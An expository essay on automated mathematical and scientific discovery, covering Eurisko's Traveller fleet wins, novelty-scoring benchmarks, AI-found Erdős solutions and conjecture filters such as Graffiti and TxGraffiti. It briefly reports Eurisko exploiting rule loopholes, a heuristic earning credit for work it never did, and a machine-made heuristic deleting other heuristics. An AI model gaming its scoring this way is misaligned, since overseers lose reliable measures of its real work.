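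The second fault arose during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", when Eurisko produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. If Eurisko had reached it last, all the other heuristics it had made would already have been gone. Locking the scoring code would not necessarily have helped, because deleting bad heuristics was part of Eurisko's normal work.

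### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in the Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments of the science-fiction game Traveller, where its rules could not change how it was judged. Each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on a war fleet of up to 100 ships, each with about 50 features to decide on. Most battles involved little tactical skill, so the better design usually won.

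Lenat had never played the game. He added 146 units to Eurisko by hand, describing weapons, types of damage and how to simulate a battle. He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour and one enormous gun. Most human entrants brought something similar. The game's designers had also concluded from a detailed mathematical model that about twenty giant ships was the best design.

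Eurisko made changes to fleets and had them fight. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser and drafted several rules, each of which would have favoured the winning design. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed further fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. The changes were random at first, but patterns soon emerged. For example, fleets did better with smaller ships, more ships and more armour.

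Johnson puts the number of simulated battles before the first tournament at about 10,000. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing time, which probably covers the fleets for both years, since he submitted the paper in August 1982. The energy gun's unit dates from 4 June 1981, a month before the first tournament, and one machine running continuously for a month provides only about 720 hours, though Lenat sometimes used more than one.

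Lenat also went through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, usually after an overnight run. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked, so Eurisko's scores in this domain included a good deal of his own judgment. He divided the credit for the win about 60/40 between himself and Eurisko, adding that neither could have won alone. He wrote that Eurisko had come up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them. The split is his impression, not a measurement, but it is more candid than most later accounts of the win.

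Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five were of one type, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's 20. Eurisko lost more ships but a smaller share of its fleet, 16% against 25%. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

Eurisko found one of its strangest ships by accident. In a simulated battle, the only survivor on its side was a tiny, unarmed "lifeboat" that the enemy could not hit. The final fleet included ships of this kind and a type designed to destroy any that an opponent brought. In the last round, Lenat told his opponent that if he began to lose, he would leave only the fast ship in the front line, withdraw and repair the others, and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

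The organisers then changed the rules, banning repairs, for example. For 1982 Eurisko produced a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules had come out only a week or so before the tournament, which would not have been enough time to design the first fleet. He credited general heuristics that Eurisko had learned in 1981, such as one that favoured nearly extreme designs. This is the best evidence that Eurisko's heuristics were useful beyond the rules under which it learned them. But Lenat also had a year to learn about the game, and he didn't test how much the heuristics contributed.

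According to Lenat, the organisers said they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He stayed away.

### Why a winning fleet was not a discovery about ships

Under the tournament rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. A crew of 370 became 100, and a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101:

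| Crew aboard | Crew needed | Crew after one hit | Can the ship still fight normally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 | 10 | No |
| 101 | 99 | 100 | Yes |

Two extra people therefore made the ship immune to the first such hit. Lenat does not say which fleet used this trick. The published list of the 1981 fleet gives crew numbers for five of its six ship classes, and none is 101, so he may have meant the 1982 fleet or a design that Eurisko never entered.

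The rule was a crude way to represent casualties, and the advantage came entirely from the sudden drop at each power of ten. On a real ship, two more sailors would make almost no difference, so "a crew of 101 survives the first hit" is true only in the game.

Many of Eurisko's other findings were of the same kind. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) describes fighters that carried just enough equipment to reach the battle without a carrier ship and then threw it away. Eurisko had found this design without rating it highly, so in this case a person had to recognise its value. After the organisers revised the rules, another loophole was to have a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it would not slow the rest of the fleet.

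Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found "unrealistic loopholes" rather than fundamental rules of ship design. He didn't consider this a failure, since the aim was to win the tournament. He seems right, because the tournament was supposed to identify the best fleet under its rules and presumably did, whereas H59's score was supposed to indicate useful work that H59 never did. The victory is misleading only if someone cites it as evidence that Eurisko understood naval warfare.

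Players have pointed out how poorly the fleet would have done outside the tournament. In *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 mailing-list discussion, Munn, Clark and colleagues reprint the 1981 designs and try to make sense of them. One contributor noted that no ship could make an interstellar jump without its external fuel tanks, so an enemy could shoot off the tanks, leave, and wait 30 days for the fleet to run out of power. Another suspected that the fleet carried many feeble weapons to absorb damage, because the rules let a defender choose which weapon a hit destroyed. Lenat gives the same explanation, at least for the single laser that most of the ships carried.

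### What players dispute

Most of the players' accounts date from years later, and some are by people who never took part. Their first complaint is that the 1981 fleet was illegal. In the forum discussion *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, one contributor argues that the referees should have disqualified the fleet because it needed drop tanks (fuel tanks that a ship can jettison) to meet the minimum jump distance. Another replies that drop tanks became illegal only in 1983. Lenat's paper supports the reply, since it lists the elimination of drop tanks among the changes coming that year.

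The lifeboat tactic is more disputed. In another forum discussion, *Eurisko and TCS*, Pete accepts that a literal reading of the rules probably allowed it but considers it "way over the line". Another player there says that no published rule allowed a fleet to sink its own ships, so a referee must have permitted it.

Lenat's claim that the 1981 win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States also needs qualifying. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, lists three national tournaments that year, with three different winners and no play-off between them. It assumes that Eurisko would have beaten the other two because their fleets were conventional. But in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft preserved among Lenat's files, Housman (1982) reports that the 1981 winners were "Rocks", ships built from asteroids, rather than the wedge-shaped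 "Star Destroyers", and that the best weapon was the nuclear missile. Most of Eurisko's ships were rocks with missiles. If Housman meant all three tournaments, the other winners had used much the same design, though they might have copied Eurisko's.

At Eurisko's own tournament, a similar but less extreme fleet came second, so at least one person had reached the main idea without the program. Eurisko's fleet differed in its lifeboats and the ships for destroying them, which decided the final without firing a shot.

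It is also unclear how much of Eurisko the win required. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, raises the suspicion that anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer could have found a winning fleet. The obvious comparison with Eurisko would have been a search that keeps the winner of each battle and changes it slightly. Lenat thought there were far too many possible fleets to search systematically or purely at random, but this method does neither. Nobody in the discussion reports having tried it. The Traveller files found with Eurisko's source code might now make the comparison possible.

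### How Lenat judged the other results

Lenat applied Eurisko to several other subjects, where the standard of success varied a great deal:

| Subject | Main result | What judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet design | Two tournament wins | Human opponents, under the organisers' rules |
| Lisp programming | A faster test for equality | Running time |
| Chip design | A compact device with two logical functions | Lenat's group, which included a chip specialist |
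| Simulated evolution | Rules about which traits should change together | Lenat's own simulation |
| Mathematics | About 200 interesting concepts | Eurisko's ratings, then human inspection |

The Lisp result was minor but easy to check. Lisp has a fast, strict test for equality called EQ and a slower, looser one called EQUAL. Eurisko correctly conjectured from examples that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL. A heuristic then led it to try adding an EQ test at the start of EQUAL to speed it up. To Lenat's surprise, this worked, because a small bug in that version of Lisp made EQUAL needlessly slow when its two arguments were the same object. The discovery led to an immediate fix. Eurisko also replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code, but most of those changes introduced errors.

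Lenat worked on chip design with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who specialised in it. Eurisko combined regions of metal and semiconductor into possible three-dimensional devices, and about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. The best used seven regions to compute the logical functions NAND and OR at the same time. Lenat reports that it became the basic building block of the group's three-dimensional chip designs, so specialists at least found it worth using in their designs. He does not report that anyone manufactured it. Johnson mentions another of Eurisko's designs, a memory cell that Lenat said would work most efficiently on the surface of a Möbius strip.

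Lenat describes a fabricated chip, an inverter in which one piece of metal controls two gates, as an example of what one of Eurisko's heuristics can produce. But Gibbons and a colleague had published a paper on such an inverter in 1980, and in 1982 Lenat was still calling chip design Eurisko's most recent task. The fabricated chip was therefore probably their work, not Eurisko's.

In the evolution experiments, simulated animals improved quickly when heuristics guided their mutations and hardly at all when the mutations were random. The fleet experiments lacked this kind of comparison. But Lenat had built the simulated world too, and he acknowledged that nobody knew whether the idea had any biological validity.

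Eurisko's mathematical results had the weakest test. The program started with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another thousand in roughly 500 hours. It rated 200 of these as interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. They included 11 useful heuristics, but Lenat was disappointed that none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. He suggested that mathematics was too well explored, the explanation he had given for AM, or that he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

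One of the 11 heuristics was to look for a fast algorithm for any inverse function that Eurisko was going to use, even if only once. Eurisko had learned this from factoring, the slow inverse of multiplication. The heuristic is sensible, but Lenat had already applied it when he gave AM a faster way to factor numbers, so it was new only to the program. He does not say who inspected the other concepts, or whether anyone looked for them in the mathematical literature.

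## How can a known result be recognised as known?

Lenat noticed that many of the "new" concepts Eurisko produced were equivalent to ones it already had, and he called the task of detecting them the "recognition problem". The same problem arose when a person typed in a concept that the program already had in another form.

Lenat had Eurisko compare only the slots that defined a concept, in a way that depended on what they contained:

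- If a definition was a set of conditions joined by "and", the program ignored their order and compared the conditions themselves.
- If the slot held a procedure for computing a function, Eurisko ran both procedures on test inputs and checked whether the answers agreed.

After comparing two concepts on test inputs, Lenat's program could examine any matches in more detail. Lenat acknowledged that this didn't solve the general problem, but it worked well enough in practice. A complete solution is impossible, because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Agreement on test inputs can also be misleading. For every whole number *n* from 2 to 340, *n* is prime exactly when it divides 2ⁿ − 2. A comparison that stopped at 300 would therefore merge these two concepts, although they differ at 341, which divides 2³⁴¹ − 2 but equals 11 × 31.

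Many of Eurisko's new functions were constant, returned their input unchanged, or did the same thing as the function they came from. This happened so often that the program created three new types of slot to deal with it.

Eurisko compared about 1,200 mathematical concepts, all in one format, and a match showed only that a concept was not new to the system. Checking whether an output is new to the published literature is harder, because it requires comparison with millions of papers, where the same result can appear in very different forms.

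### From matching words to matching theorems

In any group of six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. This standard theorem holds for any six things and any mutual relationship between them. Suppose a generator proposes, as a law of biology, that any six proteins include three that all bind to one another or three of which no two bind. The law is true, but it is the same theorem applied to proteins instead of people.

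The simplest way to look for an earlier version is to search for shared words and phrases. This catches copying, but it could miss the earlier version here because the two statements have little in common beyond the numbers.

Embeddings are more flexible because they can match synonyms. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a text's novelty is its distance from the nearest earlier papers. However, the protein law would probably land among papers on protein interactions, far from any paper on the mathematics of acquaintance.

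Some measures use a paper's reference list instead of its text. Uzzi and colleagues (2013) treated a paper as more novel if it cited sources that rarely appear together. This may be a reasonable sign that a paper has brought two fields together, but it does not compare the result with earlier ones. A paper on the protein law that cited both biochemistry and combinatorics would look novel because of its citations, whether or not the law was already known. A generator can also produce any reference list.

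A stronger method is to retrieve related papers and have a language model compare them with the proposal. A capable model could match the protein law to the old theorem if it were given the right paper. But a search based on the proposal's terms will mostly return papers about proteins.

Retrieval also helps less than one might expect when the vocabulary is not so different. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, gave six model judges five abstracts of related work alongside each machine-learning idea. On a mixture of human and machine-generated ideas, the judges' accuracy, measured by a score called macro-F1, changed by between −2.0 and +5.2 points. Only one of the six changes was statistically significant. (The reliability of such judges is a larger subject.)

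Formal search goes furthest in removing a result's specialist vocabulary. To state the protein law in Lean, someone would have to represent the proteins as six objects and binding as a symmetric relation, leaving little of the biology. Lean's `exact?` command then searches for an existing theorem that directly proves the statement.

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used this command to filter conjectures that OpenAI's o3 model had written from 40 files of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Of the 12,289 statements the model produced, 10,950 were grammatical Lean. The exact? check removed 6,820 of these, or 62%, and the researchers counted the remaining 4,130 as novel. They also added accepted conjectures to the material that exact? could use, so that it removed repeats as well. For example, once the system had the statement that an open set equals its own interior,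 exact? recognised the same statement under a different name. Eurisko had the same recognition problem, but its matching procedure was much weaker.

A match is conclusive, because Lean has checked that the conjecture follows from a known theorem. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that a conjecture is new, because a statement that follows from two library theorems together can still pass as novel. This is one reason LeanConjecturer has further filters. The prompt also asked for theorems "similar but not identical" to the ones in each file, so a "novel" conjecture may be only a slight variation on an existing theorem.

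The bigger limitation is that, according to Feng and colleagues, Lean contains only a tiny proportion of the research literature. For example, the written disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library lacked. If a generator had proposed that result as a conjecture, exact? would have found no match, and the conjecture would have counted as novel.

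### How an old theorem gets a high novelty score

Some evaluators combine embeddings and a model's opinion into a single number. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, score research ideas from 0 to 5. Their system first rewrites an idea under four headings, such as its main target and its methods. It then retrieves related papers and measures how similar each one is to the idea. The highest similarity counts for more than the average, since one close predecessor is enough to undermine a claim of novelty:

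*W* = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

The system converts this into a similarity-based novelty score, *S*, which falls as *W* rises:

*S* = 5 / (1 + exp(12(*W* − 0.72)))

A weighted similarity of 0.72 gives a neutral score of 2.5. Finally, the system adds a language model's own rating of the idea's novelty, *M*:

Novelty = 0.7 × *S* + 0.3 × *M*

The table applies the formula to the theorem about six people, using invented similarities and ratings that are plausible for this system. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues used to set the formula's midpoint, the average similarity was 0.68, and a quarter of similarities were below 0.61.

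| Version of the theorem | Highest similarity | Average similarity | *S* | *M* | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Protein version, model does not recognise it | 0.65 | 0.55 | 3.95 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Protein version, model recognises it | 0.65 | 0.55 | 3.95 | 0 | 2.8 |

In the second row, changing the vocabulary more than doubles the score, although the mathematics is the same. The third row is more worrying, because the model has identified the old theorem and given it zero for novelty, but the similarity score has more than twice the weight and keeps the total above neutral. When Wang and colleagues ran LigBench on 50 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, the accepted papers averaged 2.63 for novelty, which is lower than the old theorem's total.

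Wang and colleagues gave similarity the larger weight because they considered it more objective. Their combined score correlates slightly better with human ratings of novelty (0.724) than similarity alone (0.698) or the model alone (0.651). But an average over ordinary ideas would barely reflect a failure to recognise old results in disguise unless many of the ideas were such results. The team also had PhD-level researchers compare 100 pairs of ideas on overall quality, contribution and soundness, but not on novelty.

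A simple fix would be to override a high novelty score when the model names an earlier result and someone confirms the match. Averaging two measurements makes sense when both are noisy estimates of the same thing, but it makes less sense when one provides decisive evidence that the result is already known.

### Adding the paper itself to the record

It is hard to test a novelty score directly, because nobody has a reliable list of how novel papers really are. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, avoid the problem by changing the prior record instead. They score a paper against a collection of earlier work, add a copy of the paper to the collection and score it again. If *s(P, C)* is the score of paper *P* against collection *C*, then a sensible measure should satisfy

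*s(P, C ∪ {P})* < *s(P, C)*.

A paper should look less novel once the record contains it, and no one has to decide how novel it was to begin with.

Liu and Zhai ran this test on 100 papers from each of ten areas of AI research. In other versions, they added a paraphrase instead of a copy, or paraphrased a quarter of the paper's individual claims and put each into a different earlier paper. The table gives the percentage of papers whose score fell, for six of the systems they tested. An unchanged score counted as a failure.

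| System | How it assesses novelty | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Word matching | 100% | 60% | 2% |
| Yin | Distance to the nearest embedding | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| RND | Density of nearby embeddings | 99% | 97% | 53% |
| NovaScore | Model compares individual claims | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| AI Scientist judge | Literature search, then a model's verdict | 70% | 73% | 50% |
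| RAG-Novelty | Model's rating, with retrieved papers | 28% | 26% | 24% |

The embedding methods did very well on paraphrases, so ordinary rewording within a field is unlikely to cause them to miss a known result. The protein law would be a problem only because it moves the theorem to a different subject. However, a system passes if its score falls at all, so one whose score dropped from 4.0 to 3.9 when an exact copy appeared would pass every time and still rate the copy as highly novel.

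In another test, Liu and Zhai replaced the collection with papers from a distant field, and the nearest-embedding method rated every paper as more novel. This is correct for a method that compares a paper with whatever collection it is given, but it also means that searching the wrong field will make almost anything seem new.

An evaluator who checked the systems only against human reviewers would have ranked RAG-Novelty best, although it was the worst at noticing copies. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, while no other system got above 0.18. When Liu and Zhai replaced the summary of related work it received with one for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. They concluded that its scores depended mainly on the title and abstract, and that reviewers' novelty ratings were largely ratings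 of quality. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared.

OpenNovelty, a system that writes an assessment and cites evidence for it, performed much better in a smaller trial. It identified every exact copy and at least 96% of paraphrases. When Liu and Zhai scattered a paper's claims across other papers, it traced 76–78% of the cases, and it raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. This suggests that models can do the comparison when they must cite a particular source for each claim.

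The scores performed poorly on real prior work. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding the named paper to the collection lowered the nearest-embedding score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, the score did not change because another paper was already closer. The named paper was typically about the eighth closest. NovaScore fell in 24% of cases but rose in exactly as many, so its response was effectively random.

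The test is also limited for language models, because Liu and Zhai could control which papers a model retrieved but not what it had learned in training. If the model had already learned the paper's contents, adding a copy would give it no new information. The test collections were small, with one or two thousand papers each, so searching the full literature would be harder.

People can also look for an idea's source instead of rating its novelty. According to Sternlicht and colleagues, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had annotators trace machine-generated research documents back to earlier work to detect plagiarism. A named source is much better evidence than a low novelty rating, because anyone can read the two documents and dispute the match.

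### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems when he came across Problem 339, which looked too easy to be open. He entered it into ChatGPT and learned that a solution had already been published. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then located solutions to nine more problems in the same way, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

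GPT-5 found papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved ten Erdős problems. In a post on X, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, wrote that the model had "found solutions" to ten problems that nobody had solved before and had advanced 11 more. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". The Decoder reports that the researchers involved admitted the mistake and that most of the posts disappeared.

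Part of the trouble was the phrase "found solutions", which can mean working out an answer or looking one up. The rest was the word "open". Bloom explained, in a reply that Slashdot quotes, that it meant "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", but Weil had taken it to mean that no such paper existed. On the site, Bloom asks visitors to search the literature themselves before putting much effort into an open problem.

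Sawhney and Sellke's own account, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), is accurate. It lists ten Erdős problems for which they found published solutions, though for one they found a solution to only the second half, and ten more with partial results in the literature. This work was useful because Erdős's problems are scattered across many sources, and mathematicians had wasted time on some that were already solved.

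### Why searches miss old answers

Problem 707 shows that a search can't rely on the problem's own history. Marshall Hall's counterexample was decades older than Erdős's question, so Hall could not have mentioned the problem, and no trail of citations leads from it back to him. Feng and colleagues describe the counterexample as offhand. Someone found it, without AI, by recognising that an example given for another purpose also answered Erdős's question.

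The answer to Problem 281 was split between two earlier results. Erdős and Ronald Graham posed the problem in 1980, and in early 2026 Neel Somani used an AI model to find an elegant proof using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Another user of the site then pointed out that a little-known theorem of Rogers immediately reduces the problem to a result Erdős had proved with Harold Davenport in 1936. Rogers's theorem was apparently not available online, so even a perfect internet search might have missed it. Erdős seems not to have known about it either.

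Mathematicians can even overlook their own work. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians launched First Proof, a set of ten problems whose solutions they had found but not yet published. They had tried the problems on language models beforehand to check that no answers were in the training data. Scientific American reports that soon after the launch, someone found a partial proof of Martin Hairer's problem in an archived copy of his own website.

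### What DeepMind's run added

Google DeepMind's run over 700 open Erdős problems was largely an exercise in recognition. At first, Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 meaningful correct answers into four groups:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| The agent solved the whole problem, and nobody had found an earlier solution | 2 |
| The agent solved part of a problem, and nobody had found an earlier solution | 3 |
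| The agent found a solution, and people later located an older one | 3 |
| The agent located a published solution | 5 |

After a later correction, the counts were four new results and nine already in the literature. At least one of the full solutions in the top row, the answer to Problem 652, follows immediately from existing results, which makes it a trivial output by the usual definition.

The five located solutions included Problem 333. The agent, Aletheia, had found the published answer in early December 2025, about two weeks before Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced GPT-5.2 Pro's proof as the first of its kind. Knowing about that paper would have saved them from a public mistake, which is a good argument for running a separate literature search before announcing a result, even if the generator's output includes a claim to have checked.

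Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism" in connection with the three rediscoveries, which may or may not have been independent. If a model reproduces an argument without citing anyone, the result may be mistaken for a new one, and the earlier mathematician also loses the credit.

Agreement between systems does not show whether a result is already known. Aletheia found a simple counterexample for Problem 397, and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI tool, Aristotle, later found the same one. People noticed the nearly identical olympiad question only afterwards. The two systems may have reached the counterexample independently because it was easy, or both may have seen the olympiad solution in training, but it would not be new in either case.

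### Where the tally stands

The website's totals have changed less than the headlines might suggest, partly because Bloom keeps adding problems:

| Date | Problems listed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 685 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 645 |

*Erdős problems in the AI era* tracks the database that Bloom and Terence Tao maintain. In October 2026, it counted 576 problems as resolved and listed Lean solutions for 318.

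A problem moves from open to solved whether someone proves it or finds an old proof in the literature, so none of these totals is a count of discoveries by AI. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before the rush of AI results, 111 problems moved from open to solved, and some of those solutions were already years old. Between October 2025 and February 2026, AI tools helped to move about 100 more, mostly through literature searches.

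The proportion of new proofs has probably risen since then. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a DeepMind agent resolved nine of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each, and that OpenAI's Astra model solved three more Erdős problems in August. But Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, solved only 3% of the 68 problems in the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty.

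### Why the unit distance disproof was different

When OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture on 20 May 2026, people could soon be confident that it wasn't in an old paper, because so many specialists had studied the problem. Most of them were presumably trying to prove the conjecture, so their failure to find a counterexample is little evidence that one was hard to find. But any of them would have wanted to know about a published counterexample, since it would have ended their attempt at a proof.

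A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that an earlier solution exists. Suppose each person who works on the problem would come across it with probability *q*. If *n* people have independently found nothing, the probability that an earlier solution exists is

*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*).

Suppose the prior probability *p* that a result is already in the literature is one half, and the probability *q* that a single search would find it there is one in five. After one unsuccessful search, the probability that the result is already in the literature is 44%. After 30, it is about 0.1%. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest why the same announcement deserves suspicion for an obscure Erdős problem and much less for a famous one.

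The formula optimistically assumes that the searches are independent. Specialists tend to read the same journals and search for the same terms, so 30 of them could all miss a paper in another field. The model's construction did use algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. But any counterexample would have to be about points in the plane at unit distance, and it is hard to imagine someone publishing one without noticing that it contradicted Erdős's conjecture.

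Nine mathematicians also examined the result closely and commented on it in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Others improved the result within weeks, and Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved several important problems within days. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used such techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. If an old paper had contained the main idea, someone would probably have found at least one of these consequences before 2026.

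## How are trivial conjectures filtered out?

A literature search can only find results that somebody has written down. Most true statements are too dull to write down, and a generator can produce them without limit. For example, if a quantity is at most 10, then it is also at most 11, at most 12, and at most 10 plus the number of primes below a million. These weaker bounds are all true, and the last is probably new, but none of them adds anything useful to the original.

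*Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) traces the problem to the late 1950s, when Hao Wang's Program II generated many formulas in propositional logic. The difficulty was finding the few that a mathematician might care about.

*AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026) explains geometrically why so many conjectures are trivial. Each known example is a point whose coordinates are its numerical properties. A linear inequality that holds for every example is a line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, with all the points on one side. There are infinitely many of these, but most could be moved closer to the points without crossing any. Only the ones that fit tightly against the points are informative.

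### Graffiti: beat every stored bound

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, which dates from the mid-1980s, made conjectures mainly about graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. According to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023), Graffiti tried inequalities such as *I* ≤ *J* + *K*, where each letter stands for either the number 1 or a numerical property of a graph. It proposed an inequality only if no graph in its database was a counterexample.

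This still left far too many conjectures, so Fajtlowicz added a rule that he called the Dalmatian heuristic. *The Optimist* (2024) divides it into a truth test and a significance test. For upper bounds on a property α, with stored bounds *f*₁, …, *f*ₖ, a new bound *f* must satisfy two conditions:

- α(*G*) ≤ *f*(*G*) for every graph *G* in the database.
- *f*(*G*) is smaller than all of *f*₁(*G*), …, *f*ₖ(*G*) for at least one graph *G* in the database.

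For example, let α be the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Let *n* be the number of vertices and δ the minimum degree, which is the smallest number of neighbours that any vertex has. Suppose the program has stored the bound α ≤ *n* − 1 and is considering α ≤ *n* − δ:

| Graph | α | Stored bound, *n* − 1 | Candidate, *n* − δ |
|---|---|---|---|
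| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Five-cycle | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Four-vertex path | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The candidate is true for all three graphs and beats the stored bound on the triangle and the five-cycle, so the rule accepts it. The old bound is now redundant because it never beats the new one. Graffiti would remove the old bound from the main list but keep it elsewhere, in case someone later refuted the new one.

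But graph theorists already know the candidate, and its proof is short. Any vertex in the largest independent set has at least δ neighbours, none of which can be in the set, so the set has at most *n* − δ members.

The Dalmatian rule therefore removes conjectures that add nothing to the stored ones, but it can keep results that mathematicians already know. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) says the rule guarantees that no new relationship is "a mere iteration of a known one", which is correct only if "known" means "already stored". The rule would have rejected the candidate if Fajtlowicz had entered the textbook bound beforehand, or if the database had contained only the four-vertex path, where the two bounds are equal.

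*Conjecturing-Based Discovery of Patterns in Data* (2020) describes a version of the rule that stops the search once the best stored bound gives the exact value for every example. Here the search would continue, because the best bound for the five-cycle is 3 and the true value is 2.

### What TxGraffiti changed

Randy Davila has developed TxGraffiti, a successor to Graffiti, since 2016. Graffiti built formulas from a menu of operations and then tested them. TxGraffiti starts with a simple template, such as α ≤ *mx* + *b*, and calculates the best coefficients. For each numerical property *x* and each class of graphs, it chooses *m* and *b* to minimise the total gap

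Σ (*mxᵢ* + *b* − αᵢ), subject to αᵢ ≤ *mxᵢ* + *b* for every stored graph *i* in the class.

The program never proposes a looser bound than it has to, so it doesn't follow "at most 11" with trivial variants such as "at most 12". This also means that a run ends, because there are only so many combinations of property and class to try.

TxGraffiti then ranks the bounds by "touch number", the number of stored graphs for which a bound is exact. It goes down the list once and accepts a bound if it is exact for some graph where no previously accepted bound is exact. (It also keeps alternative formulas that are exact for the same graphs as an accepted bound.) This test is stricter than Graffiti's. The candidate in the table would still pass because of the triangle, but its improvement on the five-cycle, from 4 to 3, would not count.

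One of TxGraffiti's conjectures was that α ≤ μ in any regular graph (one where every vertex has the same number of neighbours) with at least one edge. The matching number μ is the largest number of edges that have no vertex in common. The bound is exact for the five-cycle, where both numbers are 2. Mathematicians later proved the conjecture and a more general version for all connected graphs.

The regular case has a short proof. In an *r*-regular graph, any *k* vertices of a largest independent set have *rk* edges leading out of the set. Each vertex outside the set receives at most *r* of these edges, so the *k* vertices together have at least *k* neighbours. By Hall's marriage theorem, from 1935, every vertex in the set can then be paired with a different neighbour, which gives a matching of size α.

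Davila points out that the matching number is quick to compute, whereas the independence number is hard to compute in general, so the bound is useful even though a strict reader might call it trivial. A filter that discarded every conjecture with a short proof would have discarded this one.

Another of Davila's examples is harder to defend because it follows from two standard facts. TxGraffiti produced the conjecture that γ ≥ ⅔*R* in connected graphs where no vertex has more than three neighbours. Here γ is the total domination number, the size of the smallest set of vertices that includes a neighbour of every vertex, and *R* is the Randić index, a sum over edges that depends on the degrees at their ends. In a graph with *n* vertices, γ ≥ *n*/3 because each vertex in the set is a neighbour of at most three others. *R* is never more than *n*/2, so ⅔*R* is at most *n*/3. The filter could not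 detect this because it compares the values of bounds on stored graphs and does not search for proofs.

Some of the program's other conjectures were much harder. Several concern the zero forcing number, which is the smallest number of vertices that one must colour for a certain rule to spread the colour to the whole graph. Davila reports that two of these took substantial structural analysis and case work to prove. Another conjecture, still open, is that the zero forcing number is at most α + 1 in connected graphs with no more than three neighbours per vertex (with one exception). So the filtered output contains research problems, but we can't tell from a selection of successes what proportion of it was worth reading.

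### Adding a list of known theorems

Pastorek's AutoGraphForge, which builds on TxGraffiti, provides a rough idea of that proportion. It has a list of 559 known relations and can recognise simple combinations of them. For example, a graph's vertex-connectivity κ is at most its edge-connectivity λ, which is at most its minimum degree δ. The inequality κ ≤ ½λ + ½δ might look new, but it is just an average of two known bounds. More generally, suppose the known upper bounds on a property are *B*₁, …, *B*ₖ. A candidate bound *R* is redundant if some weights *wⱼ*, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, make

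*R* − Σ *wⱼBⱼ* ≥ 0

for every graph in the class. The program uses linear programming to look for the weights.

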